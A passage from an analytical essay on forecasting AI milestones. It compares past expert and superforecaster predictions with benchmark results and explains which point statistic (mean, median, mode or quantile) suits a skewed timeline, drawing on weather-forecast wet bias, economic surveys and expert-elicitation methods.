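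The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. So a general tendency to expect too little technical progress can't explain the AI errors.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. At the end of 2025, it asked experts to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

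A reader pointed out that this score came from GPT-5.2 solving five of only 15 problems. An AI that solves such problems 14% of the time would get at least five of the 15 right about 5% of the time. But the question is about the best score by any model. If ten equally good models took the test and their results were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one scored that high. The result is still evidence that 14% was too low, but it is weaker evidence than the jump from 14% to 33% suggests.

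The panel's time-horizon forecasts also look too low. In April and May 2026, its members predicted the longest task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey closed.

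Forecasters who follow AI closely did better. Epoch AI reports how well 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and posts about AI, answered forecasting questions about the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | slightly low |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
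| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% | too low |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | slightly low |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% | too high |

Five of the seven medians were too low. If each median were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five would be too low 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence of bias.

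Forecast dates for general AI have moved both earlier and later. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the expected date of the first general AI system was mid-2057 in 2022. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that it moved to October 2031 within a year. In February 2026, the date was April 2033, according to a page stored by Longterm Wiki. By late October 2026, it had moved earlier again, to November 2030.

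The forecast date moved 1.5 years later, from October 2031 to April 2033, over about 2.6 years. If the 2023 forecast had been lognormal with the same logarithmic spread as the running example, the passage of time without the milestone would alone have moved its median 1.4 years later, so the move doesn't show that the 2023 forecast was too early. During 2026, however, the date moved more than two years earlier even though time passed without the milestone, so forecasters must have been responding to news.

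Metaculus also asks about a less demanding "weakly general" AI. The Lifeboat Foundation's repost of *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) gives the forecast as January 2026. That month passed with the question still open, and by October the forecast was September 2027. But even a well-calibrated median forecast is too early about half the time, so one miss is not surprising.

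Individual forecasters have changed direction too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who gave at least two dated forecasts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, several moved them later and only one moved them earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier. The comparison is rough because the forecasters defined AGI differently and some of their intervals are the post's guesses.

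The author took this history as a reason to update immediately. But a forecaster who had reasoned the same way at the end of 2024 would have moved their date earlier just before most of the other forecasters began moving theirs later.

Prominent public predictions about AI have mostly been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. By September 2026, this small site had settled five and judged four to be misses. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one hit was the Olympiad gold medal, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely. Because the site selects bold claims, its count doesn't represent AI forecasts in general.

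The timing of the evidence also distorts both records, because before a milestone arrives, only date forecasts that were too early can have failed. If AGI arrives in 2035, a forecast of 2025 will look wrong from 2026, but a forecast of 2060 will look fine until 2035.

Forecasts of benchmark records have the opposite problem. Records only go up, so a year-end forecast can be proved too low as early as January, but can't be proved too high until the year is over. The LiveCodeBench and time-horizon forecasts both looked too low long before their deadlines. A count is fair only once every forecast with the same deadline has resolved.

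The direction of error is known only for some forecasts. Broad panels of forecasters have tended to underestimate benchmark scores, but there is no comparable evidence of bias in forecasts of AGI dates, because AGI hasn't arrived yet.

### Correcting a bias from a few cases

Shifting a forecast by a known bias helps on average, but forecasters have to estimate the bias from past errors. If the *n* past errors are independent and have standard deviation *s*, the variance of their average is *s*²/*n*. Correcting by that average removes the squared bias from the mean squared error but adds *s*²/*n*, so it helps only if the true bias is larger than *s*/√*n*. With four past cases, the bias has to be more than half the standard deviation of the errors.

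The 2025 survey is close to this limit. On the four benchmarks scored in percent, results averaged 6.6 points above the median forecasts. The standard deviation of the errors was 12.1 points, so *s*/√*n* is 6.0. Even if the true bias is exactly 6.6 points, adding all of it to the next forecast would barely help.

A partial correction is safer. The best fraction is bias² ÷ (bias² + *s*²/*n*), which is 54% here, a correction of about 3.5 points. This is generous, because it assumes the estimated bias is the true one.

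The four errors also aren't independent, because they come from the same year and largely the same AI models. Epoch AI notes that scores on these benchmarks are quite strongly correlated. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the four errors carry only as much information as 1.6 independent ones. A full correction would then help in a year with different surprises only if the true bias exceeded a threshold of at least 9.6 points.

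Cotra made a large correction after very little new data. After METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, she raised her end-of-year forecast from 24 hours to more than 100. She knew the measurement was noisy, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, and other AI agents had completed projects that would take people weeks or months.

Recent models can finish week-long tasks, which suggests that 24 hours was too low. But a working week is well short of 100 hours, so she may have overcorrected, though the comparison is uncertain because METR changed its tasks.

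Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a more gradual response. Its author didn't change his view much when two models beat his expectations, because some models are bound to be large jumps. He changed it more when the next release also beat his expectations.

A bias on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Forecasters who underestimated a benchmark by 10 points therefore have little basis for moving their AGI date by any particular number of years.

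Forecasters can often learn more from a few errors by looking for their causes. Many of those who explained their low Cybench forecasts hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores. A forecaster who didn't extrapolate the trend can start from it next time. Results from the 2022 tournament support that change, because individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

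Part of the error in the revenue forecasts had a cause that is even easier to fix. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on old data for OpenAI, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which closes only about a fifth of the gap between the median forecast and the result. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in one year, which is little evidence of how fast it will grow in the next.

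## Which single number should a forecaster report?

A forecaster whose distribution is skewed has no single best answer to "When will AGI arrive?", because the question doesn't specify how the answer will be judged. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that anyone who requests a point forecast should name either a statistic, such as the mean or the median, or a loss function. A forecaster who knows the loss function can find the number with the lowest expected penalty. Without either instruction, forecasters have to guess what the reader wants, so two people with identical beliefs may report different dates.

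The Australian Bureau of Meteorology asked its professional forecasters to predict each day's maximum temperature but had no policy on which statistic they should report, according to *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2021). This became a problem when the Bureau wanted to compare their forecasts with automated ones.

A simulation by Gneiting shows how such a comparison can go wrong. Three forecasters predicted the value of a volatile asset 100,000 times. A statistician, who knew the process that generated the values, always gave the correct mean. An optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest mean squared error. But the pessimist had a lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist had a lower average error as a share of the forecast (0.87 against 0.97). The statistician lost on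 these two measures only because they don't reward reporting the mean. A forecaster who had the same knowledge but gave the median had a mean absolute error of 0.86.

The same thing can happen in the running example, where the time to a milestone is lognormal with a median of 4 years. A forecaster who knows this distribution and reports its mean of 6.6 years has an expected absolute error of 5.05 years, slightly more than the 4.97 years for someone who knows nothing and always says "2 years".

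### From the penalty to the number

The mean is the best forecast under squared error. The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, and only the mean has zero bias.

The median is the best forecast under absolute error. Moving the forecast one day later adds a day to the error if the milestone comes before the forecast, and removes a day if it comes after. Moving later therefore reduces the expected error as long as the milestone is more likely to come after the forecast than before it. The gain stops when the two are equally likely, which is at the median. In the running example, the expected absolute error is 4.5 years for the median and 5.3 years for the mode.

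Businesses often use the absolute percentage error, which is the error as a share of the outcome. Between 44% and 52% of respondents used it in three of the four surveys that Gneiting cites. This measure favours early dates, because a forecast that is too early can be wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too late can be wrong by any percentage. The best forecast in the running example is 1.5 years, which is the mode, as it is for any lognormal distribution. If the judge divides the error by the forecast instead of the outcome, the best forecast rises to 10.9 years.

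The Australian Bureau chose its loss function by asking which errors the public would mind most. Taggart explains that the team preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, but absolute error ranks these the other way. The team also preferred an error of 9°C and a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C, but squared error ranks these the other way. They settled on Huber loss, which grows with the square of the error up to a chosen size, here 3°C, and linearly beyond that. The best forecast under Huber loss usually lies between the median and the mean. In the running example, it is 4.4 years with the switch at 3 years.

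### Why nobody can score a mode fairly

A statistic is **elicitable** if there is a loss function for which only reporting that statistic minimizes expected loss, for every distribution under consideration. Such a loss function is called strictly consistent for the statistic. Announcing it in advance gives forecasters a reason to report the statistic truthfully. The mean, the median and all other quantiles are elicitable under mild conditions.

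For the mode, the obvious loss function gives no penalty for an exact hit and the same penalty for every miss. But the chance that a milestone arrives at exactly the predicted instant is zero, so every forecast has the same expected penalty. Gneiting didn't know whether another loss function would work. Heinrich's *The mode functional is not elicitable* (2014) proved that none does for continuous quantities in general.

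Heinrich's proof uses distributions with a tall peak that contains very little probability. Suppose the forecaster in the running example moves 0.1% of the probability to a single day nine years from now, when a company plans to release a model. That day is now the most probable, so the mode jumps from 1.5 years to 9, while the median barely moves. A judge would expect only about one in a thousand comparable milestones to arrive on the day given this extra probability, so the outcomes would provide almost no evidence of whether the forecaster gave the right mode.

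Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that the mode isn't elicitable even if every distribution is continuous and has only one peak. Their proof uses distributions that are almost flat. For example, Anna might spread her probability nearly evenly over years 2 to 6, with a barely visible peak at year 3, and Ben might do the same with his peak at year 5. A loss function for the mode would have to make "3" the better answer for Anna and "5" the better answer for Ben.

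As the peaks shrink, both distributions approach the same flat distribution, so "3" and "5" must have the same expected penalty under that distribution. The same argument applies to every other flat distribution that covers both years. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler show that the two answers must then have the same penalty for almost every individual outcome, so such a loss function gives Anna no reason to say "3" rather than "5".

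Judges can recover some non-elicitable statistics from elicitable ones. For example, they can ask for the mean and the mean of the squared outcome, then calculate the variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squared outcome. Dearborn and Frongillo (2019) proved in *On the indirect elicitability of the mode and modal interval* that no finite set of elicitable statistics is enough to calculate the mode, provided the statistics meet a technical condition that nearly all natural ones satisfy. If a distribution has enough separate peaks, it is possible to change their heights so that a different peak becomes the tallest but every requested statistic stays the same.

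A judge can elicit a forecast closer to the mode by accepting near misses. Suppose a forecast counts as a hit if the milestone comes within *c* years of it. The best forecast is then the midpoint of the 2*c*-year window most likely to contain the milestone. In the running example, that midpoint is √(1.47² + *c*²) years, or 1.6 years for a tolerance of six months and 5.2 years for a tolerance of five years. A narrow tolerance brings the best forecast close to the mode, but even the best forecast then rarely hits (16% of the time with a tolerance of six months).

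Near misses are also an unreliable guide to the mode when data are limited. Dearborn and Frongillo describe a simulation by Heinrich that used a distribution with two peaks of different heights. For each of six tolerances, he ran 1,000 trials and found the window that contained the most data points. At every tolerance, the window's midpoint was closer to the higher peak in at most 438 trials, which is worse than chance. Narrowing the tolerance below a certain point made the results worse.

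The problem disappears if forecasters choose from a fixed list of years and every wrong answer carries the same penalty. A forecaster should then name the most likely year, and there is usually only one. Gneiting (2017) proved in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* that this works only if the penalties are equal. Suppose the running example's forecaster chooses between "within 2 years" (24%), "2 to 5 years" (34%) and "after 5 years" (41%). The most likely answer is "after 5 years". If being wrong by two categories carries twice the penalty of being wrong by one, the best answer is "2 to 5 years", with an expected penalty of 0.66, compared with 0.83 for "after 5 years".

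A forecasting site that wants to rank forecasters on the year they consider most likely should fix the list of possible years in advance and score all wrong answers equally. If it wants near misses to earn partial credit, it should ask for medians or whole distributions. Readers can still find the most likely year from a published distribution.

### The most likely year depends on the ruler

The answer also depends on how the list divides time into periods. With one-year periods, the most likely period in the running example is the second year, at 16%. With two-year periods, it is years three and four, at 25.6%, just ahead of the first two years at 24.4%. The most likely two-year period doesn't include the most likely year, as with the presidential terms in Kokotajlo's forecast.

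The mode also depends on the scale. The running example peaks at 1.5 years on a scale of calendar years but at 4 years on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster could also work with speed, measured as the share of today's remaining distance to the milestone that AI covers each year. A wait of 4 years is then a speed of 25% a year. The table gives each statistic as calculated on each of the three scales, then converted back into years.

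| Scale | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until the milestone | 1.5 years | 4 years | 6.6 years |
| Logarithm of the number of years | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Speed, as share of the distance per year | 10.9 years | 4 years | 2.4 years |

All three rows describe the same beliefs. Changing the scale stretches some periods and squeezes others, which moves the peak. It doesn't change which outcomes come before year 4 and which come after, so the median stays at year 4. The 25th percentile also stays at 2.0 years, although on the speed scale it becomes the 75th percentile because a short wait means a high speed.

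The choice of scale similarly affects what counts as a near miss. Gneiting cites the medical statisticians Henderson, Jones and Stare, who suggested that a prediction of how long a patient will live is reasonably accurate if it is within a factor of two. By that standard, "4 years" has a 51% chance of being accurate in the running example, and "1.5 years" has a 33% chance. If the forecast has to be within six months instead, "1.5 years" is the better answer, with a 16% chance compared with 10% for "4 years".

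### When one kind of error costs more

Forecasting a milestone too late may be worse than forecasting it too early. If a government expects powerful AI in ten years and gets it in three, it has seven fewer years to prepare than it planned for, whereas preparing seven years too soon wastes some money.

Suppose each year by which the forecast is too late costs *L*, and each year by which it is too early costs *E*. Let *p* be the chance that the milestone comes before the forecast date. Moving the forecast one year later raises the expected cost by about *L* × *p* and lowers it by about *E* × (1 − *p*). The best forecast is where these are equal:

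*p* = *E* ÷ (*L* + *E*)

The best forecast is therefore a quantile. If a year too late is three times as bad as a year too early, *p* is 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 25%. The 25th percentile of a bell curve is 0.67 standard deviations below its centre, so the forecaster in the running example should report 4 ÷ *e*^0.67, or 2.0 years. If a year too early counts as 1 unit of loss, this forecast has an expected loss of 5.4 units, compared with 6.4 for the median and 10.1 for the mean.

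| Cost of a year too late : cost of a year too early | Best quantile | Best forecast in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 9 : 1 | 10th percentile | 1.1 years |
| 3 : 1 | 25th percentile | 2.0 years |
| 2 : 1 | 33rd percentile | 2.6 years |
| 1 : 1 | median | 4.0 years |
| 1 : 3 | 75th percentile | 7.9 years |

The formula can also show how someone would have to weigh the two kinds of error for a given forecast to be best. The mode is at the 16th percentile, so it would be the best forecast for someone who thinks a forecast that is a year too late is 5.3 times as bad as one that is a year too early. The mean, at the 69th percentile, would suit someone who thinks a year too early is 2.2 times as bad as a year too late.

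The formula assumes that every extra year of error does the same harm. If harm instead grows with the square of the error, but a forecast that is too late still does three times as much harm as one that is too early by the same amount, the best forecast is 4.3 years. This is later than the median, even though late forecasts do more harm, because the long tail contains outcomes decades away and squaring makes the harm from missing them very large. A forecaster therefore needs to know how harm grows with the size of the error, as well as which direction of error is worse.

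People with the same beliefs can need different quantiles. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a betting example. Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet that the milestone will take more than 6 years, which the forecaster in the running example gives a 34% chance. If a $100 stake returns $400, the bet is worth taking when the chance is above 25%, or equivalently when the 75th percentile is later than year 6. The forecaster's 75th percentile is 7.9 years, so they should bet. If the same stake returns only $150, the chance has to be above 67%, which means the 33rd percentile has to be later than year 6. The forecaster's 33rd percentile is 2.6 years, so they should decline.

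### Should the headline include the costs?

Forecasters disagree about whether to shade the number they publish, which means moving it away from what they believe because one error would be worse than another. In the running example, a forecaster who believes the median is 4 years might announce "2 years" so that people prepare in time.

The argument for shading is that many readers act on the headline and never see the distribution. Few will work out how much an error in each direction would hurt them and then look up the matching quantile. If nearly all of them would suffer more from a late forecast than from an early one, an early headline leaves them better off than the median would. They may also forgive a false alarm more readily than a missed warning. If a forecaster advises one organization and knows how much it would lose from an error in either direction, reporting the quantile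 that minimizes its expected loss follows Gneiting's recommendation.

But forecast errors don't affect all members of the public in the same way. An emergency planner may lose more from a forecast that is too late, while a company that builds a data centre years before anyone needs it loses more from one that is too early. If each loses three times as much from an error in its worse direction as from an equal error in the other, the planner needs a forecast of 2.0 years and the company needs one of 7.9 years. The Australian Bureau faced a similar mix of users, and Taggart reports that it didn't consider penalties that treat forecasts above and below the outcome differently.

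Readers also can't undo shading. Even if they know that "2.0 years" is a 25th percentile, they need to know the spread to find the median. The median is 4 years if the logarithmic standard deviation is 1, as in the running example, but 2.9 years if it is 0.5. If the forecaster hasn't disclosed the shading, readers can't tell whether "2.0 years" is shaded or an honest median.

Shading can also lead readers to adjust twice for the same asymmetry. Suppose a planner mistakes a shaded forecast of "2.0 years" for a median, assumes the spread in the running example, and treats a late forecast as three times as bad as an early one. The planner will then prepare for the milestone to arrive in 1.0 years, though the forecaster gives only a 9% chance that it will arrive by then. That date would be right if late forecasts were about ten times as bad as early ones, which neither the planner nor the forecaster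 believes.

### The wet bias

Rain forecasts are useful for testing shading because thousands of them can be checked against what happened. Some public forecasts have overstated the chance of rain, a tendency known as the wet bias. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 of the US broadcaster's forecasts with rainfall at 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

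A common explanation is that the forecasters did this on purpose. Gizmodo's *Why Do We Force Weather Forecasters to Lie to Us?* blames the public, which minds an unexpected downpour more than an unexpectedly dry day. A Wealth of Common Sense's *Forecasting and Your Local Meteorologist* reports that the forecasters admit doing it to gain viewers.

Bickel and Kim suggest that the bias may have been unintentional. The Weather Channel's staff didn't set the probabilities directly. They changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the probability. The software could have caused the bias, so the data show that the forecasts overstated the chance of precipitation, but not that anyone did this deliberately.

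The Weather Channel gave a 50% chance in only 3,397 forecasts, compared with 12,690 at 40% and 11,535 at 60%. A Wealth of Common Sense quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that commercial forecasters avoid saying 50% because it might seem indecisive. This claim about motives is also open to doubt. The gap was especially wide for forecasts seven to nine days ahead, and at that range, at least, software was mostly responsible for it, since staff rarely touched those forecasts.

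Whatever caused the bias, it hurt users who had already weighed the consequences of a wrong forecast for themselves. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10% would have carried it on all 4,930 occasions when the same-day forecast was 20%, though the actual chance was below 10%. The bias would not have affected someone who cancels a picnic only when the chance is at least 50%, because forecasts from 40% to 90% were accurate enough to take at face value.

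Users couldn't have corrected the bias by subtracting a fixed amount either. On average, same-day forecasts were 5 percentage points too high, forecasts seven days ahead were 1.5 points too low, and forecasts eight days ahead were 5 points too high. The bias also changed over time. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from three providers between November 2008 and October 2010. By then, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were only 3 points too high in the cooler half of the year and less than 1 point too high in the warmer half.

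The US National Weather Service had the opposite bias, with next-day forecasts about 2 percentage points too low in the cooler months and 3 points too low in the warmer ones. But it didn't display a 0% chance and usually didn't display 10%. Bickel and colleagues counted every missing number as 0%, because they thought most users would do the same. Leaving out small probabilities can therefore mislead readers even when nobody has deliberately biased the forecast.

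These studies didn't measure whether people made better decisions with the biased forecasts, so some may have benefited. But outsiders needed a large record of forecasts and outcomes to discover the bias. Readers of AGI forecasts have no such record, since AGI will arrive at most once under any given definition. If a forecaster biases an AGI date without saying so, nobody will be able to work out by how much.

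This is a strong case against undisclosed shading in public forecasts, but not a reason to hide the early dates. A forecaster worried that people will prepare too late can say "there is a one-in-four chance that it comes within two years, and even odds within four". This is true, and it warns the planner while letting the company see that a longer wait is quite possible. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who called ignoring uncertainty when communicating forecasts "an extreme form of inconsistency". A median reported alone ignores uncertainty as much as a shaded date does.

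### What each number is good for

The mode is most useful to someone who has to work out one future in detail. Scenario writers have to date each event and decide which companies are ahead, how many chips they have and who is in government. Starting from the most likely date gives them a future they find plausible. An organization that can rehearse only one year's conditions has a similar reason to choose the most likely year. Central banks also use the mode. The Bank of England, for example, uses it as its central projection for inflation, although Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler note that the Bank also publishes the mean and median.

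But even the most likely year is unlikely to be the right one. In the running example, the second year has only a 16% chance, and the milestone has a 76% chance of coming later. An organization that makes a detailed plan for only that year should know what it will do if the year passes without the milestone.

The mean is the right number for a budget that has to cover many cases. Suppose a foundation funds 100 projects that each cost $1 million a year until they reach their own milestones. If the waiting times are independent and follow the running example, the total cost will average $660 million, with a standard deviation of about $86 million. If the foundation budgeted for the median wait on every project, it would set aside $400 million and almost certainly run out.

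The mean is much harder to defend for a single AGI date. Any chance that AGI never arrives would make the mean infinite. Even without that chance, the mean depends heavily on the far tail. In the running example, the latest 10% of outcomes contribute 39% of it.

The median is the best default for a forecaster who doesn't know who will use the number. It has a simple meaning, and it marks the same outcome whether the forecast uses a linear or a logarithmic scale. Changes to the far tail don't affect it as long as the same share of probability stays beyond the median. A judge can also score it. But the median doesn't show how likely a capability is to arrive much earlier.

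The median can also be unstable when a forecaster is undecided between two views. Suppose they think a milestone will take about 3 years if current methods are enough and about 20 years if it needs a new approach. They model these cases as bell curves with standard deviations of 0.5 and 3 years. If they give current methods a 52% chance of being enough, the median is 3.9 years. If they lower that to 48%, the median jumps to 14.7 years, even though their beliefs have hardly changed.

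Neither of the other two statistics solves this problem. The mode stays at about 3 years until the chance that current methods succeed falls to roughly 14%, because the early peak is so narrow. The mean moves smoothly, from 11.2 to 11.8 years, but when the chance that current methods succeed is 52%, the forecaster gives the milestone only about a 0.2% chance of arriving within a year of the mean. This forecaster should give both dates and the probability of each view.

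## How do expert surveys ask for and report skewed beliefs?

Every quarter, the European Central Bank (ECB) asks professional forecasters for single-number predictions of inflation, growth and unemployment, without telling them which statistic to report. In a special survey, the ECB (2024) asked the forecasters which one they use. Of those who answered, 46% said the mean of their probability distribution, 23% the mode and 20% the median. In 2008, 75% had said the mean. The panel's average forecast could therefore have shifted over those years even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

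### Checking forecasters against their own probabilities

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks for both a point forecast and the probability that growth or inflation will fall in each of ten ranges. *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2006) compares the two in 3,173 forecasts that 116 people made between 1992 and 2004.

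The probabilities a forecaster gives to ranges of outcomes limit where their mean and median can be, but locating the mode takes an assumption. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to inflation between 0% and 1%, 20% to 1–2%, 30% to 2–3%, 20% to 3–4% and 10% to 4–5%. The probabilities add up to 40% at 2% inflation and 70% at 3%, so the median is between 2% and 3%. The mean is lowest if all the probability in each range is at its lower end, which gives 1.8%, and highest if it is all at the upper end, which gives 2.8%. The mode could be anywhere, so Engelberg and colleagues assumed that it was in the range with the most probability, here 2–3%. On that assumption, a point forecast of 3.5% can't be this forecaster's mean, median or mode.

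| | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth forecasts outside the limits, first quarter | 17% | 25% | 15% |
| Growth forecasts outside the limits, fourth quarter | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| Inflation forecasts outside the limits, first quarter | 18% | 21% | 16% |
| Growth forecasts outside the limits that were too high, all quarters | 73% | 74% | 59% |
| Inflation forecasts outside the limits that were too low, all quarters | 94% | 78% | 88% |

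The three statistics were usually close together, so most point forecasts were compatible with all of them, and the data don't show which one most people reported. The mismatches shrank during the year because forecasters became more certain as data came in. AGI forecasts are far more uncertain than forecasts of this year's growth, so the choice of statistic matters much more for them.

When point forecasts fell outside the limits, they mostly implied a better economy than the forecaster's own probabilities did. This may be partly because some forecasters report the mode. If they see a small chance of a deep recession, their distribution has a long tail towards low growth, so its mode is higher than its mean. That fits the drop from 73% to 59% in the table, but it can't explain why 88% of the inflation mismatches were still below the mode's limits.

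The tilt also partly reflected individual forecasters' habits. Among forecasters whose growth forecast was above the limits for their mean, 25% also gave a forecast above the limits in the next quarter, compared with 8.5% of those whose forecast had been within them. Engelberg and colleagues recommended that surveys stop asking for point forecasts and instead ask for probabilities, then calculate the median and the spread from those.

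Michael Clements, an economist at the University of Warwick, disagreed, because the probabilities may be less reliable than the point forecasts. In *Explanations of the inconsistencies in survey respondents' forecasts* (Clements, 2010), he found that the point forecasts were more accurate than the means of the same forecasters' probability distributions. Some forecasters hadn't updated their probabilities when new information arrived.

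*Probability Distributions or Point Predictions?* (Clements, 2012) examines how forecasters revise their forecasts during the year. A forecaster should rely mostly on the usual growth rate early in the year and give more weight to new data later. The point forecasts broadly followed this pattern, but the means of the distributions followed it much less clearly. When Clements tested each person's distributions against the outcomes, about half failed at least one test. The distributions tended to be too gloomy, with too much probability on high inflation and, early in the year, on low growth. The "rosy" point forecasts may therefore have looked rosy only because the distributions were too gloomy.

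The ECB's special survey suggests why the probabilities might be worse. Respondents said that more than 75% of their distributions were essentially based on judgement, compared with 40% of their point forecasts. Only two respondents routinely checked how accurate their distributions had been.

Clements's results are a good reason to keep asking for a number, but not for a number alone. A survey can ask for both a labelled median and several probabilities, then return the answers to any respondent whose median conflicts with their probabilities.

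### Asking for the ends before the middle

People who have just named a central value tend to adjust too little from it when they estimate the extremes, which psychologists call anchoring. This makes their intervals too narrow, and it can hide skew if they place both extremes about equally far from the central value. Specialists in expert elicitation, the practice of turning experts' judgement into probability distributions, have developed several ways to limit anchoring.

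Roger Cooke's method asks each expert for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of every quantity. It also includes calibration questions, usually about ten, whose answers the analysts know or will learn. If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. Analysts give more weight to experts whose results come close to these shares and whose intervals are informative. The method doesn't prevent anchoring, but it gives less weight to experts whose intervals are too narrow as a result.

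Experts often give intervals that are too narrow. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, analysed 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts and found that outcomes were concentrated in the tails of the experts' distributions. In one study, whose full results they print, 20 experts on ice sheets each answered 16 calibration questions. The true value was outside the expert's 90% interval in at least 128 of the 320 cases (40%), compared with the 10% expected from well-calibrated intervals.

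In the same study, the choice of question explained 55% of the variation in where the true value fell within the experts' distributions, while the choice of expert explained only 2%. When one expert's estimate was too low, most of the others' were too. Asking more experts doesn't remove errors they share, and AI researchers who read the same papers and use the same models may well share some.

The order of the questions is important in the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). Each expert first privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then gives a median and, in the most common version, the quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles). The group then discusses its differences and tries to agree on the distribution that an impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion.

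Starting with the limits makes experts think about extreme cases before they have a central value to defend, but they may then anchor on the limits. In the running example, an expert might give limits of 1 and 14 years, whose midpoint is 7.5 years, nearly twice the median of 4. The quartiles provide a check, because they and the median should divide the future into four equally likely periods. That expert should be equally willing to bet on "within 2 years", "2 to 4 years", "4 to 7.9 years" and "later".

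The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") also asks for the extremes first. Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess and finally their confidence that the truth lies in the range. They then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss them and make a second private estimate. Because experts choose their own confidence level, they don't have to estimate a 10th percentile, which few people can do easily.

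Analysts then stretch each range to a common confidence level. Suppose an expert says 2 to 10 years, with a best guess of 4 and 60% confidence. To get an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies both distances from the best guess by 80 ÷ 60. The new interval is 1.3 to 12 years, which still extends three times as far above the best guess as below it. This rule can fail for dates. If the expert had the same best guess but gave a low end of 0.5 years and 50% confidence, the interval would start 1.6 years in the past. Applying the rule to the logarithm of the waiting time avoids this.

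Project planners often ask for three numbers, a low, a most likely and a high duration, and combine them as follows:

expected duration = (low + 4 × most likely + high) ÷ 6

The formula approximates the mean. It moves the estimate from the mode towards the longer tail, so a planner who reports the result accounts at least partly for skew. But the most likely value still has two-thirds of the weight, and if planners ask for it first, it can also pull the low and high estimates towards it.

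The result also depends heavily on which percentiles "low" and "high" refer to. In the running example, the true mean is 6.6 years, but the formula gives 3.6 years with the 10th and 90th percentiles, 4.6 with the 5th and 95th, and 7.9 with the 1st and 99th. Someone who uses this formula for an AI milestone should therefore say which percentiles they used, though publishing the percentile values directly would be simpler.

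Surveys can also anchor people through the ranges they offer. *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2019) tested this on 282 students in Frankfurt, who estimated quantities such as the number of dots on a screen and the city's highest temperature on a past day. One group gave probabilities for four fixed ranges. The other gave three numbers, each with a different penalty rule. Overestimates were penalized three times as heavily as underestimates for one number, equally for another, and one-third as heavily for the remaining one. By the rule from the previous section, the best answers were the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, respectively.

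The group with fixed ranges gave distributions that were too narrow. The other group's distributions were not too narrow, but they were off-centre for the dots and the temperature. Eyting and Schmidt think the ranges gave uninformed participants a useful hint about plausible values. In a survey about AGI, nobody knows the right ranges, so any hint would only reflect the organizers' opinion.

### What AI Impacts asks researchers

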